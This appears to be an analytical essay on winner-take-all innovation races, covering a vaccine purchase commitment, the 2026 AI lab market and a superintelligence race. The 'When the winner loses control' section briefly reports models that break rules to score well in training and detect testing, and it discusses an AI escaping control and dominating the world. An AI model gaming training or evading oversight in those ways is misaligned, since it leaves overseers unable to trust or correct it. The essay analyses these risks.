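Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mainly in poor countries. Vaccine makers had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay much. In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise future purchases of a product that meets set standards.

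Any maker of a suitable vaccine could take part if it offered a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The target for all suppliers combined was 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised 15% of the target could receive 15% of the subsidy. It received this as an extra $3.50 a dose on its early deliveries, until its share ran out.

GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed the first agreements in 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, which qualified it for $225 million. That money paid for the higher price on about 64 million of the 300 million doses, so the average price over the ten years was at most $4.25 a dose. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a vaccine priced at $2 a dose.

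The arrangement was proportional, but it was not quite a proportional-prize contest because each firm's share depended on a fixed target. Pfizer could gain more subsidy only by promising more vaccine, and doing so did not reduce GlaxoSmithKline's share unless the fund was running out. The firms still competed for orders, but the arrangement removed much of the incentive that causes overinvestment in patent races, which is to take winnings from a rival.

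Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who had advised on the programme's design, reported in 2020 that it had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global average about five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful but inconclusive, because the vaccines also differed in cost, suppliers and donor attention.

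The lives saved are not evidence that purchase commitments produce new inventions. When the scheme began, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline already had vaccines that were approved or in the last stages of development, and they could expect profitable sales in rich countries. For this reason, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the subsidy as too generous. The commitment most plausibly changed how much capacity the firms built for poor countries and how soon they built it. The case also does not show that two suppliers were better than one, because nobody tried giving the entire subsidy to a single firm.

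### One success or several suppliers

A second success is worth little to society when the first has already done the main job, as SpaceShipOne had after two flights, or when everyone can use the first cheaply, as with a mathematical proof or a published method. It is worth more when the product must be manufactured in quantity, as with a vaccine, where each dose helps only one child. A second supplier then adds capacity, puts pressure on prices and keeps some supply going if the other stops. If each of two vaccine plants has an independent 10% chance of closing in a given year, the chance that both close is 1%.

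Military buyers often pay several suppliers for these reasons. When the US Marine Corps sought a new mine-resistant vehicle in 2007, it eliminated five companies' designs after initial tests and placed orders with the two remaining firms, BAE Systems and Ideal Innovations. Halac and colleagues add that sharing a contract can encourage research at the start if the firms are unsure whether they can meet the requirements and can't see one another's progress.

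Legal rights matter as much as technology in determining how many firms can sell an invention. Any competent manufacturer could use a drug formula, but a patent can leave patients with one seller. Society may need only one discovery and still gain from several producers, and a sponsor can pay for discovery and production separately. In 1795 the French government offered 12,000 francs for a way to preserve food for its armies. Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014) recounts that the confectioner Nicolas Appert solved the problem after 15 years of failed experiments, by sealing food in airtight containers and boiling it. Appert received the whole prize but had to publish his method to collect it, so other firms could start preserving food without repeating his work.

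## Does the commercial AI market reward only the leader?

Customers, rather than a contest organizer, decide how much each AI company earns by choosing whose models to pay for. By late 2026, they were paying about $130 billion a year to two American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Google, which makes Gemini, is the third main frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models of its time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI sell cheaper models, often open-weight ones that anyone can download and run.

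The commercial AI market could reward only the leader, support several winners, or be a commodity market. In a commodity market, such as the one for wheat, buyers treat all suppliers as interchangeable and competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. Each of these three kinds of market would produce different evidence.

| Test | Winner-take-all | Several winners | Commodity |
|---|---|---|---|
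| Sales | One lab makes nearly all of them | A few labs have large shares | Many sellers, with unstable shares |
| Profit | Very large for the leader | Good for each of the few | Little for anyone |
| Lead in capability | Long and growing | Short, but long enough to sell | Almost none |
| Switching | Customers gather around the leader | Customers use several labs | Customers follow the lowest price |
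| Price of the best model | High | High, but limited by rivals | Close to the cost of running it |
| Late entrants | Rarely win customers | Win particular uses | Win customers by matching the price |

### Two labs make most of the sales

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second, according to share prospectus figures in *Anthropic*, by the private-company research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a full year, and companies calculate it in different ways, so the comparison is approximate. Still, OpenAI earns roughly 60% as much as Anthropic, while the second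 lab in a winner-take-all market would earn almost nothing.

The order of the leading companies has also changed. In a December 2025 interview recalled by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $9 billion, and it grew almost ninefold in the next ten months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI by April 2026 in data from Ramp, an expense-management company.

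A strong or weak model can change a lab's growth within months. OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to a run of Anthropic models that users disliked. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least partly because its new model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. Neither company lost most of its business during these periods.

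Google is harder to rank because it sells Gemini alongside its search, office and cloud services. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, while ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. But an audience that large doesn't guarantee the most revenue, since Anthropic took the lead by selling mainly to businesses.

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) puts the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI at 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. If that is roughly right, Google, the Chinese companies and everyone else share the remaining 14%. Corporate spending has become more concentrated, but in two companies rather than one.

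### Several firms can share sales without making a profit

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $80 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |
| Operating loss in the latest reported quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Value of the company | About $2.2 trillion (December) | $852 billion (mid-2026) |

Profit is much less evenly divided than revenue. Anthropic's loss was 3% of its revenue and included about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations, so the business was close to breaking even or slightly better. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, while OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Landymore (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's loss in a single quarter was larger than all the operating losses in Anthropic's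 history.

The labs lose money even though each sale is profitable. Nicolas cites analysts' estimates, based on Anthropic's prospectus, that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is between 65% and 85%. The estimates vary with how they treat payments to cloud partners and the cost of free users. Most of what remains goes to research, training and other costs of staying competitive. Anthropic could make a large profit for a while if it stopped developing new models, but customers would soon leave for better ones.

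This resembles the proportional contest in which three firms each received a third of the prize and spent all of it competing. OpenAI's revenue is not yet evidence that second place is profitable. But it is too early to conclude that second place is worthless, because both labs are spending now on models they hope to sell later.

Share prices don't settle the question either. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share sale in November 2026 that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. By 4 December, the shares were trading 45% higher, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. If investors expected a single winner to be worth $3 trillion, and gave Anthropic a 70% chance of winning and OpenAI a 30% chance, they would value Anthropic at $2.1 trillion and OpenAI at $0.9 trillion, close to the figures in the table. They would pay the same if they expected the two companies to share the $3 trillion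 in those proportions.

OpenAI's figure is also out of date. The company has since lowered the valuation it is seeking and still had trouble raising $20 billion.

### Leads last for months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Only their makers and chosen partners can run closed models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar gap. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier.

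The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Well-known tests may understate the lag, because developers who are behind can train their models to do well on them.

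A lead of this length is shorter than in a typical winner-take-all market and longer than in a commodity market, and it is long enough to make money. Nicolas calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new leading model every eight weeks, so by the time an open-weight model matches one of their models, the labs have usually released a newer one.

If progress speeds up, a steady lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability. So far, the gap has grown only slightly, from about seven to eight points on Epoch AI's index.

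### Old abilities become cheap, but new ones still cost more

Nicolas cites two estimates, from 2024 and 2025, of how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated a tenfold fall each year, and Epoch AI estimated about 13-fold. At the tenfold rate, the price falls by more than half in the four months open-weight models take to catch up.

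OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models, has some of the most detailed price data. Suppliers charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The prices and token shares below are from Nicolas, and the spending shares are calculated from them.

| Paid use on OpenRouter | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
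| Price of a million tokens, open-weight models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Open-weight share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Open-weight share of spending | 10% | 28% |

Open-weight models now handle most of the tokens, but closed models still receive 72% of the spending. Customers would not pay six times as much per token if they thought the two were interchangeable. The price ratio rose from 4.3 to 6.2 during the year. Nicolas attributes this to the labs replacing their best models before rivals can match them.

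The ratio doesn't show how much profit the labs make, however, because part of the difference in price comes from a difference in cost. Larger models cost more to run, and several of the most popular Chinese models are "Flash" versions designed to be fast and cheap.

Sellers of open-weight models compete more directly on price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 price changes between August and November, and 97% were for open-weight models. Only 6% of closed models changed price. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and undercut one another, while a closed model usually has one price list. Closed-model labs do cut prices, but Anthropic estimates that its reductions lowered revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter sales.

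For most of the year, cheaper tokens led customers to spend more in total. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (Mercer, 2026) reports that between early January and mid-November, the average price on OpenRouter fell by 83% and paid token use rose 44-fold, so spending rose 7.6-fold. In the last four weeks of that period, use rose by another 39% but spending did not grow. If that lasted and spread to the rest of the market, the labs would be competing for a fixed amount of money.

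These averages also fall when customers move to cheaper models, so they don't measure the price of a fixed level of ability. They leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from the labs, which are a large part of the market.

### Customers use several models at once

Sacra reports that companies often pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release does a particular task better. Routing software makes this easier by directing each request to a suitable model. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes routing as a standard feature of tools for programmers, data analysts and finance departments.

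Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. Such decisions can be costly for a lab, since Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending about ninefold in a year. This shows how fast demand is growing, but it is weak evidence of loyalty, because the same customers may have increased their spending elsewhere too. Switching providers is probably easiest for a programmer making a single request, and it is harder for a company that has connected a model to its files and built its procedures around it.

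Easy switching increases decisiveness, because a slightly better model can quickly attract a lot of work. But it also lets customers give each lab the tasks it does best, so the lab that is second overall can still earn a good deal of money.

### Late entrants win users more easily than revenue

The phone maker Xiaomi released its first AI models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they handled 53% of all tokens (Liu, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*). A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

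OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so it may exaggerate how open the market is. But the shift is visible elsewhere. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August, their first majority, on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. According to Interconnects' *How big is the open model economy today?*, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. OpenRouter handles about 30 trillion a day in total.

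American companies can buy access to Chinese models from providers outside China. Fireworks, for example, offers Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and doesn't retain customers' data, according to Sacra.

Open weights can also turn a lab's customer into a competitor. The maker of the coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. It can therefore offer users an alternative to Claude without training a model from scratch.

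Liu notes that Chinese companies have had trouble turning their lead in tokens into revenue because foreign models remain strong in the tasks customers pay most for. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models. A new company can quickly win users for cheap, routine work but will find it much harder to become the first choice for difficult work.

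### What pushes the market towards fewer labs

Training costs are the clearest pressure towards concentration because they don't depend on how many customers a lab has. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop. That is an eighth of Anthropic's annualised revenue and a fifth of OpenAI's, but a lab with $8 billion of annual revenue could not cover it from a year's sales even if serving customers cost nothing.

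Labs also need scarce computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) quotes its researchers' estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and gave this as the main reason for its lower profit margin. A smaller lab might not have been able to buy that capacity.

Distribution helps companies that already have customers for other products. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software. It also trains and runs its models on its own chips. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Google has since gained market share with its latest model. Distribution may therefore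 help a third winner survive, though it also keeps smaller companies out.

The evidence that user data locks in a lead is weaker. In theory, a lab with more users learns more about what they want and builds better models, which attract more users. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though OpenAI had a far larger consumer audience. Data from paid professional work may be more valuable than data from ordinary conversations, in which case the effect could now favour Anthropic.

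AI that speeds up its maker's own research could matter more than any of these. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A leader with such AI could use it to build the next model sooner, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. Open-weight models have stayed behind by an almost steady interval, which suggests that this had not happened on a large scale by mid-2026. That doesn't rule out a later change, and it is weak evidence about models that the labs use internally but haven't released.

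A fall in investment could also reduce the number of competitors. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railroads and argues that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In that case, the company with the most cash might survive even without the best model.

### What keeps rivals in the market

The main pressure in the other direction is that followers can catch up for less money than leaders spent. Rivals can see from a released model what is possible, and they can study its answers or train their own models on them. The short lags are consistent with such copying but don't prove it, since followers may also make the same discoveries independently.

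Open weights spread the benefit further. When a company releases the weights of a capable model, hosting companies can sell it and software makers can adapt it without paying for the original training. This makes it hard for any lab to charge much for abilities that are more than a few months old. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good as the expensive ones, and that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs.

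Companies can specialise to avoid competing for exactly the same revenue. Anthropic gets 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to PitchBook (2026). OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience and is increasing its advertising income. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has one of the most capable video generators. A company can make sales without being the best at everything, although specialists remain vulnerable if a general model overtakes them at their own task.

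Some large companies also have reasons to keep a rival in business. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also owns part of the company, sells it computing power and offers Claude to its cloud customers. If a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, Google recovers some of the loss.

### Chip and cloud suppliers are paid first

Labs spend much of their revenue on computing power, so the companies that supply it can earn a large profit even when the labs don't. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue. By early November, it had signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895 billion. About half of that falls due before 2031, at an average of roughly $105 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

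Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it stays ahead. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that an earlier version of the prospectus listed $630 billion of computing contracts with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so cloud companies pass much of what they receive on to chip makers.

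Suppliers of computing power can also own part of the labs. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Such a company can make money from selling computing power to a lab, from its stake in the lab and from its own models.

These suppliers are vulnerable to a downturn because Anthropic might be unable to pay for contracts it can't cancel. Before the November share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, far less than its commitments. When news of OpenAI's stalled revenue broke on 4 December, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12% and shares in Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, fell 8%, although a Senate hearing had also unsettled Nvidia's investors.

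Concentration may last much longer among the companies that supply AI labs than among the labs themselves. Building chips and data centres takes years, so new suppliers can't appear as quickly as new models. Labs do have some choice of chips, since Google now designs chips that rival labs use and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese ones.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts these possibilities into four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

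| | Cheap to build | Expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": models resemble medicines after their patents expire | "Brent Crude AI": a few very large companies sell a similar product |
| **Models differ** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields | "Big AI": a few companies stay ahead by spending more |

Gahntz argues that, of the four scenarios, only Big AI would justify the frontier labs' current valuations, and that chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. Even in Big AI, a few labs share the profits. No single lab takes the whole market in any scenario, so the scenarios are more useful for comparing kinds of shared market than for judging how likely a winner-take-all outcome is.

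Different parts of the 2026 market fit different scenarios. The market for the most demanding work looks most like Big AI, because the models are expensive and few companies sell them. For companies that use models for routine work, the market is closer to Generic AI, because they can choose among many cheap models. The makers of those models may not recover the high cost of training them, however, and if some give up, the market for routine work could come to resemble Brent Crude AI. Customised models and specialists such as ByteDance fit Specialized Frontiers.

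### The split that fits best

The commercial AI market in late 2026 looks most like a contest with several unequal prizes: two large ones for Anthropic and OpenAI, one of uncertain size for Google, and many small ones for companies that sell cheaper or more specialised models. A lab's sales depend not only on its rank but also on how much better its models are and for which tasks, so the market partly resembles a proportional contest with fairly high decisiveness.

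AI sales are not currently winner-take-all. The second-place lab has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, the leader changed within the past year, and customers routinely buy from both. It is fairly clear that older abilities are becoming commodities while the newest ones are not.

The division of profit is much less certain. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at its current rate of spending, so it could remain a strong competitor for some time even if second place is unprofitable. If it then cut its research and fell behind, sales that are now shared would become more concentrated. If open-weight models closed the remaining gap, even first place might bring little profit.

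Current sales are also an imperfect guide to what the labs are competing for. The labs may be sharing customers while they pursue a larger prize, such as AI that can take over most of its own development, just as several firms remain active in a patent race until one succeeds.

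## Would the first to build superhuman AI take everything?

People who call the AI race winner-take-all are usually thinking about the money and power that would go to the first lab or country to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, rather than about today's sales.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He thought this depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before any rival started, because the next project is seldom that close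 behind. If it took years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months, either could happen.

The full argument for a winner-take-all prize has five steps:

1. AI that automates AI research turns a small lead into a large one.
2. Rivals can't copy, steal or match the leader's AI in time.
3. The leader turns its AI into economic or military dominance before others respond.
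4. The leader keeps control of its AI.
5. Whoever comes second gets little or nothing.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%.

### Can AI turn a small lead into a large one?

Suppose lab A is four months ahead of lab B, and A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A has done research that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. B then speeds up too and remains four months behind, but that gap now represents ten times as much research as before.

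| Speed of research after automation | A's lead on the calendar | A's lead in research at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 times as fast | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 times as fast | 4 months | 40 months |
| 100 times as fast | 4 months | 33 years |

If each new model speeds up research further, the gap in ability keeps growing even though the gap in time does not.

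Many researchers consider a large speed-up in technological progress plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The main reason for doubt is that AI may speed up some parts of research and not others. Experiments need computing power however quickly someone writes the code for them. If AI makes half the steps in a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI makes nine-tenths of the steps ten times as fast, the project goes only 5.3 times as fast.

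The labs may have been roughly at this point in late 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

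The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. But Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

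The report and the interview are compatible, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without changing the overall pace much if improvements also become harder to find. The number of releases is a poor measure of progress, since the four Gemini 4 models that Google released in about five weeks were variants of one generation. The formal assessment is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though it is slightly older.

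Forecasts do not settle the question. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvements in which each speeds up the next, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave these odds despite expecting a fairly long wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040.

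### Could rivals copy, steal or catch up?

Computing power is the best reason to think rivals couldn't catch up with the leader. If AI does the research, a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers, and a rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran the same model, Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies. This compares two sites, not the total capacity of China and the United States, but it suggests how a leader could stay ahead of a rival that stole its model.

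A leader could also stop releasing its best models, so that followers could no longer study them.

On the other hand, the chip shortage has so far left Chinese labs only months behind. Companies can also recover quickly from a poor position. Google went more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class, and then its Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of AI ability, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports. However, Google is unusually rich for a follower, and AI had not yet dramatically sped up OpenAI's research when Google caught up.

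Theft could matter more than honest competition. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A trained model is a computer file, so one theft can transfer the results of years of work. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, if lab B stole A's latest model every month and had enough chips to use it equally well, A's lead would never exceed ten months of research at the old pace, instead of reaching 40. Whether the leader can keep rivals far behind therefore depends heavily on its security, and a lab that is racing has less time to spend on it.

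### Could the leader turn its AI into dominance in time?

Nuclear weapons are the most important military obstacle to the first builder of superhuman AI taking everything. A country with nuclear missiles that can survive an attack can refuse almost any demand. Those who expect the first builder to gain a decisive advantage reply that superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence.

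The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a rival could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Manufacturing is another obstacle. Even a brilliant design for a missile defence is useless until the sensors and interceptors are built, and a four-month lead leaves little time to build them.

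Rivals might also act before the leader succeeds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a country that sees a rival about to build it has a strong reason to attack or sabotage that rival.

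Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why rivals might not use force to stop the front-runner. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining permanent control. The front-runner therefore needs its rivals to underestimate what it is doing, because they are less likely to wait if they can see that it is about to win.

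Building superhuman AI first might not bring economic dominance. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy adds much more to a country's lasting power than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this partly to the large number of American mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to work in many industries. A country with the second-best AI could likewise overtake the leader if its companies, hospitals and government offices made better use of the technology.

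Ding's examples unfolded over decades, and a shortage of skilled people held countries back. Superhuman AI could do the work of the missing engineers, but it could not immediately supply factories, power stations or the consent of people whose work it would change. The diffusion view is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a somewhat better AI would quickly bring economic dominance, but a weaker one if the AI can do most of the work of spreading the technology.

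### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States did not use the bomb to stop it.

The American nuclear monopoly was less useful than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading western Europe. Some Americans proposed a war to prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but few people wanted another war so soon after the last. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet Union catch up sooner by giving its scientists details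 of the American design.

Countries that came second, or did not compete at all, could also do well. The Soviet Union became a superpower, and West Germany and Japan grew rich without nuclear weapons.

The comparison is limited because an atomic bomb can't help design a better bomb. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, lab A's lead is worth 40 months of research at the old pace, almost as long as the American lead in 1945. Lab B has only four months to respond, whereas Soviet scientists had four years. But lab A also has only four months to build anything and use it. A shorter race makes it harder both for rivals to catch up and for the leader to turn its invention into power.

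The United States also held back partly by choice, and a more ruthless government with the same lead might have demanded much more. So the bomb is good evidence that a large technological lead doesn't automatically bring dominance, but not that dominance is impossible.

### When the winner loses control

Unlike the winner of an ordinary contest, a lab or country that builds a superintelligence it can't control may get a disaster instead of a prize, and so may everyone else. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself dominate the world.

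Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to the leader and losing control is worth −1,000. Building the AI is then worth 45 on average if the chance of losing control is 5%, and −120 if it is 20%. The average turns negative at about 9%. Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of 9%. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and xAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have each put the probability of catastrophic failure at about 20%, while the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

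Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would make control easier, because the leader could spend part of it on safety. That is true of a lead measured in months. But under the first step of the argument, a system that does ten months of research in one also changes ten times as fast while people are trying to check it, which makes each month more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also point to existing models that knowingly break rules to score well in training, and to others that can often detect when someone is testing them. These faults make it hard to assume that a superintelligence would stay under control, though they don't prove that it would escape.

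Even if the AI obeys its owner, the country that wins the race may not be much better off. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. If that happened, a small group would win, and most Americans would be among the losers.

### How much second place is worth

Tan models two countries, each deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the countries divide its value, V. The follower gets a fraction S and the leader gets the rest. If the AGI is not safe, both countries suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

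leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The loss from a disaster, D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. When S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). The table uses a value of 100, a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 1,000.

| Follower's share of the value | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy |
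|---|---|---|
| 0% | −130 | −200 |
| 25% | −150 | −180 |
| 50% | −170 | −160 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country would rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose 130 by doing so. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region". Equal sharing removes the rush, because each country would then prefer the other to bear the burden of deploying. With these numbers, the follower's share has to be above about 44% to remove the rush, so a modest consolation prize is not enough.

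The rush is stronger if each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. By going first, it expects to avoid an extra 10% chance of losing 1,000, worth 100. That is more than the 70 it expects to gain from the AGI itself after paying for it.

Tan assumes a winner-take-all prize and sets S close to zero in the model, expecting the first AGI to speed up its own development and dominate every field. The model shows what follows from that assumption but gives no independent reason to believe it.

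*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models a race in which the winner does not take everything. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller amount, B.

Each country in this model chooses a cautious or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost, c, from the added danger. Two cautious countries have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one's chance drops to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected winnings by

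(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. When c is less than 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is more than 16, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too.

Making the prize winner-take-all by setting B to zero raises the gain from accelerating only slightly, from 16 to 20. Changing x has a larger effect. If a cautious country still has a 45% chance of being first, the gain is only 5, even when the loser gets nothing.

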